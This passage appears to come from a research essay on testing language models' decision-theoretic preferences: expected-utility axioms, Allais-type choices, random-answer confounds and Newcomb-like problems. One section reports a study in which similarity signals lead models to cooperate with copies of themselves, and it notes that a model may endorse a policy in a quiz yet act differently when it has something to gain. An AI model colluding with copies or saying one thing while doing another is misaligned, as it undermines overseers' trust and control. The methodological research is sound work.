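Several studies test whether models' preferences are consistent but do not test independence. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices between pairs of outcomes in four domains, including animals and countries. The utilities predicted further choices with 94.4 per cent accuracy, but the study also found a gap between them and the models' behaviour. Choices between sure outcomes can reveal how a model ranks them, but not how it combines outcomes with probabilities.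 An experimenter can study this by testing for what *Utility Engineering* (2025) calls the *expected utility property*, which a model has if it values each lottery at its expected utility.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found near-perfect completeness in most models, but frequent violations of the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which is a different axiom from independence despite its name. It requires that adding a third option not change how an agent ranks the first two. The violations were largest in models that tended to choose an option by its label.

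### Allais-type choices and random answers

A direct test needs pairs like those in the running example. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), on aligning AI with human preferences, gives a general form for them:

1. Choose between M for sure and a chance p of H.
2. Choose between a chance r of M and a chance pr of H.

The running example has this form, with M = $1M, the larger prize H = $3M, p = 1/2 and r = 2/3. Someone who chooses M in the first choice and the chance of H in the second shows the *common ratio effect*. The study gave human subjects such pairs of choices, and developers could use the results to learn whether an agent that acts for people will encounter these preferences.

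Random answers complicate the test because they can produce the common ratio effect even in an agent that maximises expected utility, as *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) explains. Suppose $3M has a utility of 1.8, so that the agent prefers A to B (expected utilities of 1 and 0.9) and A′ to B′ (0.667 and 0.6). It makes more mistakes when the options are closer in expected utility, so it picks A 88 per cent of the time and A′ 79 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, it picks A and B′ in about 18 per cent of trials, and B and A′ in about 9 per cent. The agent appears to lean towards the Allais pattern, but only because of its random errors.

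Language models are especially prone to this problem because they usually generate text partly at random. An experimenter should therefore repeat each question many times, or ask for the sure amount that the model values the same as each lottery. The second method also matters for people. The same paper cites a count where 78 per cent of 143 studies found evidence consistent with the common ratio effect, but valuation tests gave little support for it overall.

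*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which applies its method to language models, points out that even a reliable Allais pattern doesn't by itself identify which axiom failed. On Levi's theory, an agent with incomplete preferences can make the Allais choices while satisfying independence. The experimenter could check for gaps in the model's preferences by adding a small fee to one option.

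### Copies, predictors and a test for policies

Newcomb-like problems come closer to testing how a model evaluates policies, because the result depends on what a predictor or a copy expects or does. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gives models multiple-choice questions about such problems and measures how often two models agree. Two models answering at random would agree about 34.1 per cent of the time. One question asks whether exact copies should cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Another asks whether someone about to face Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes should wear a sleep mask so that she can't see what they contain.

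The study found that signals of similarity can induce models to cooperate. This is relevant to policy-level evaluation, since a model that cooperates because its counterpart is similar treats its own choice as evidence about what both will do. The multiple-choice answers are weaker evidence, because a model can endorse a policy in a quiz and act differently when it has something to gain. Neither result shows whether models violate independence, because the other party's behaviour changes with the policy, as in the counterfactual mugging, so the options have no part in common.

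The staged tree would allow a more direct test. An experimenter could ask a model to choose between A and B, and separately between A′ and B′, repeating both questions often enough to rule out random errors. The experimenter would then show the staged tree to the models that chose A and B′ and ask each for a plan. A later message would tell them that they had reached the node and ask for their choice. Among the models that had planned to take B, the resolute ones would still take it and the naive ones would switch to A.

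The model might take B only because its stated plan is still in the conversation. The experimenter could check this by starting a new conversation that describes the tree and places the model at the node, without the plan. An updateless model with the same preferences would still take B.
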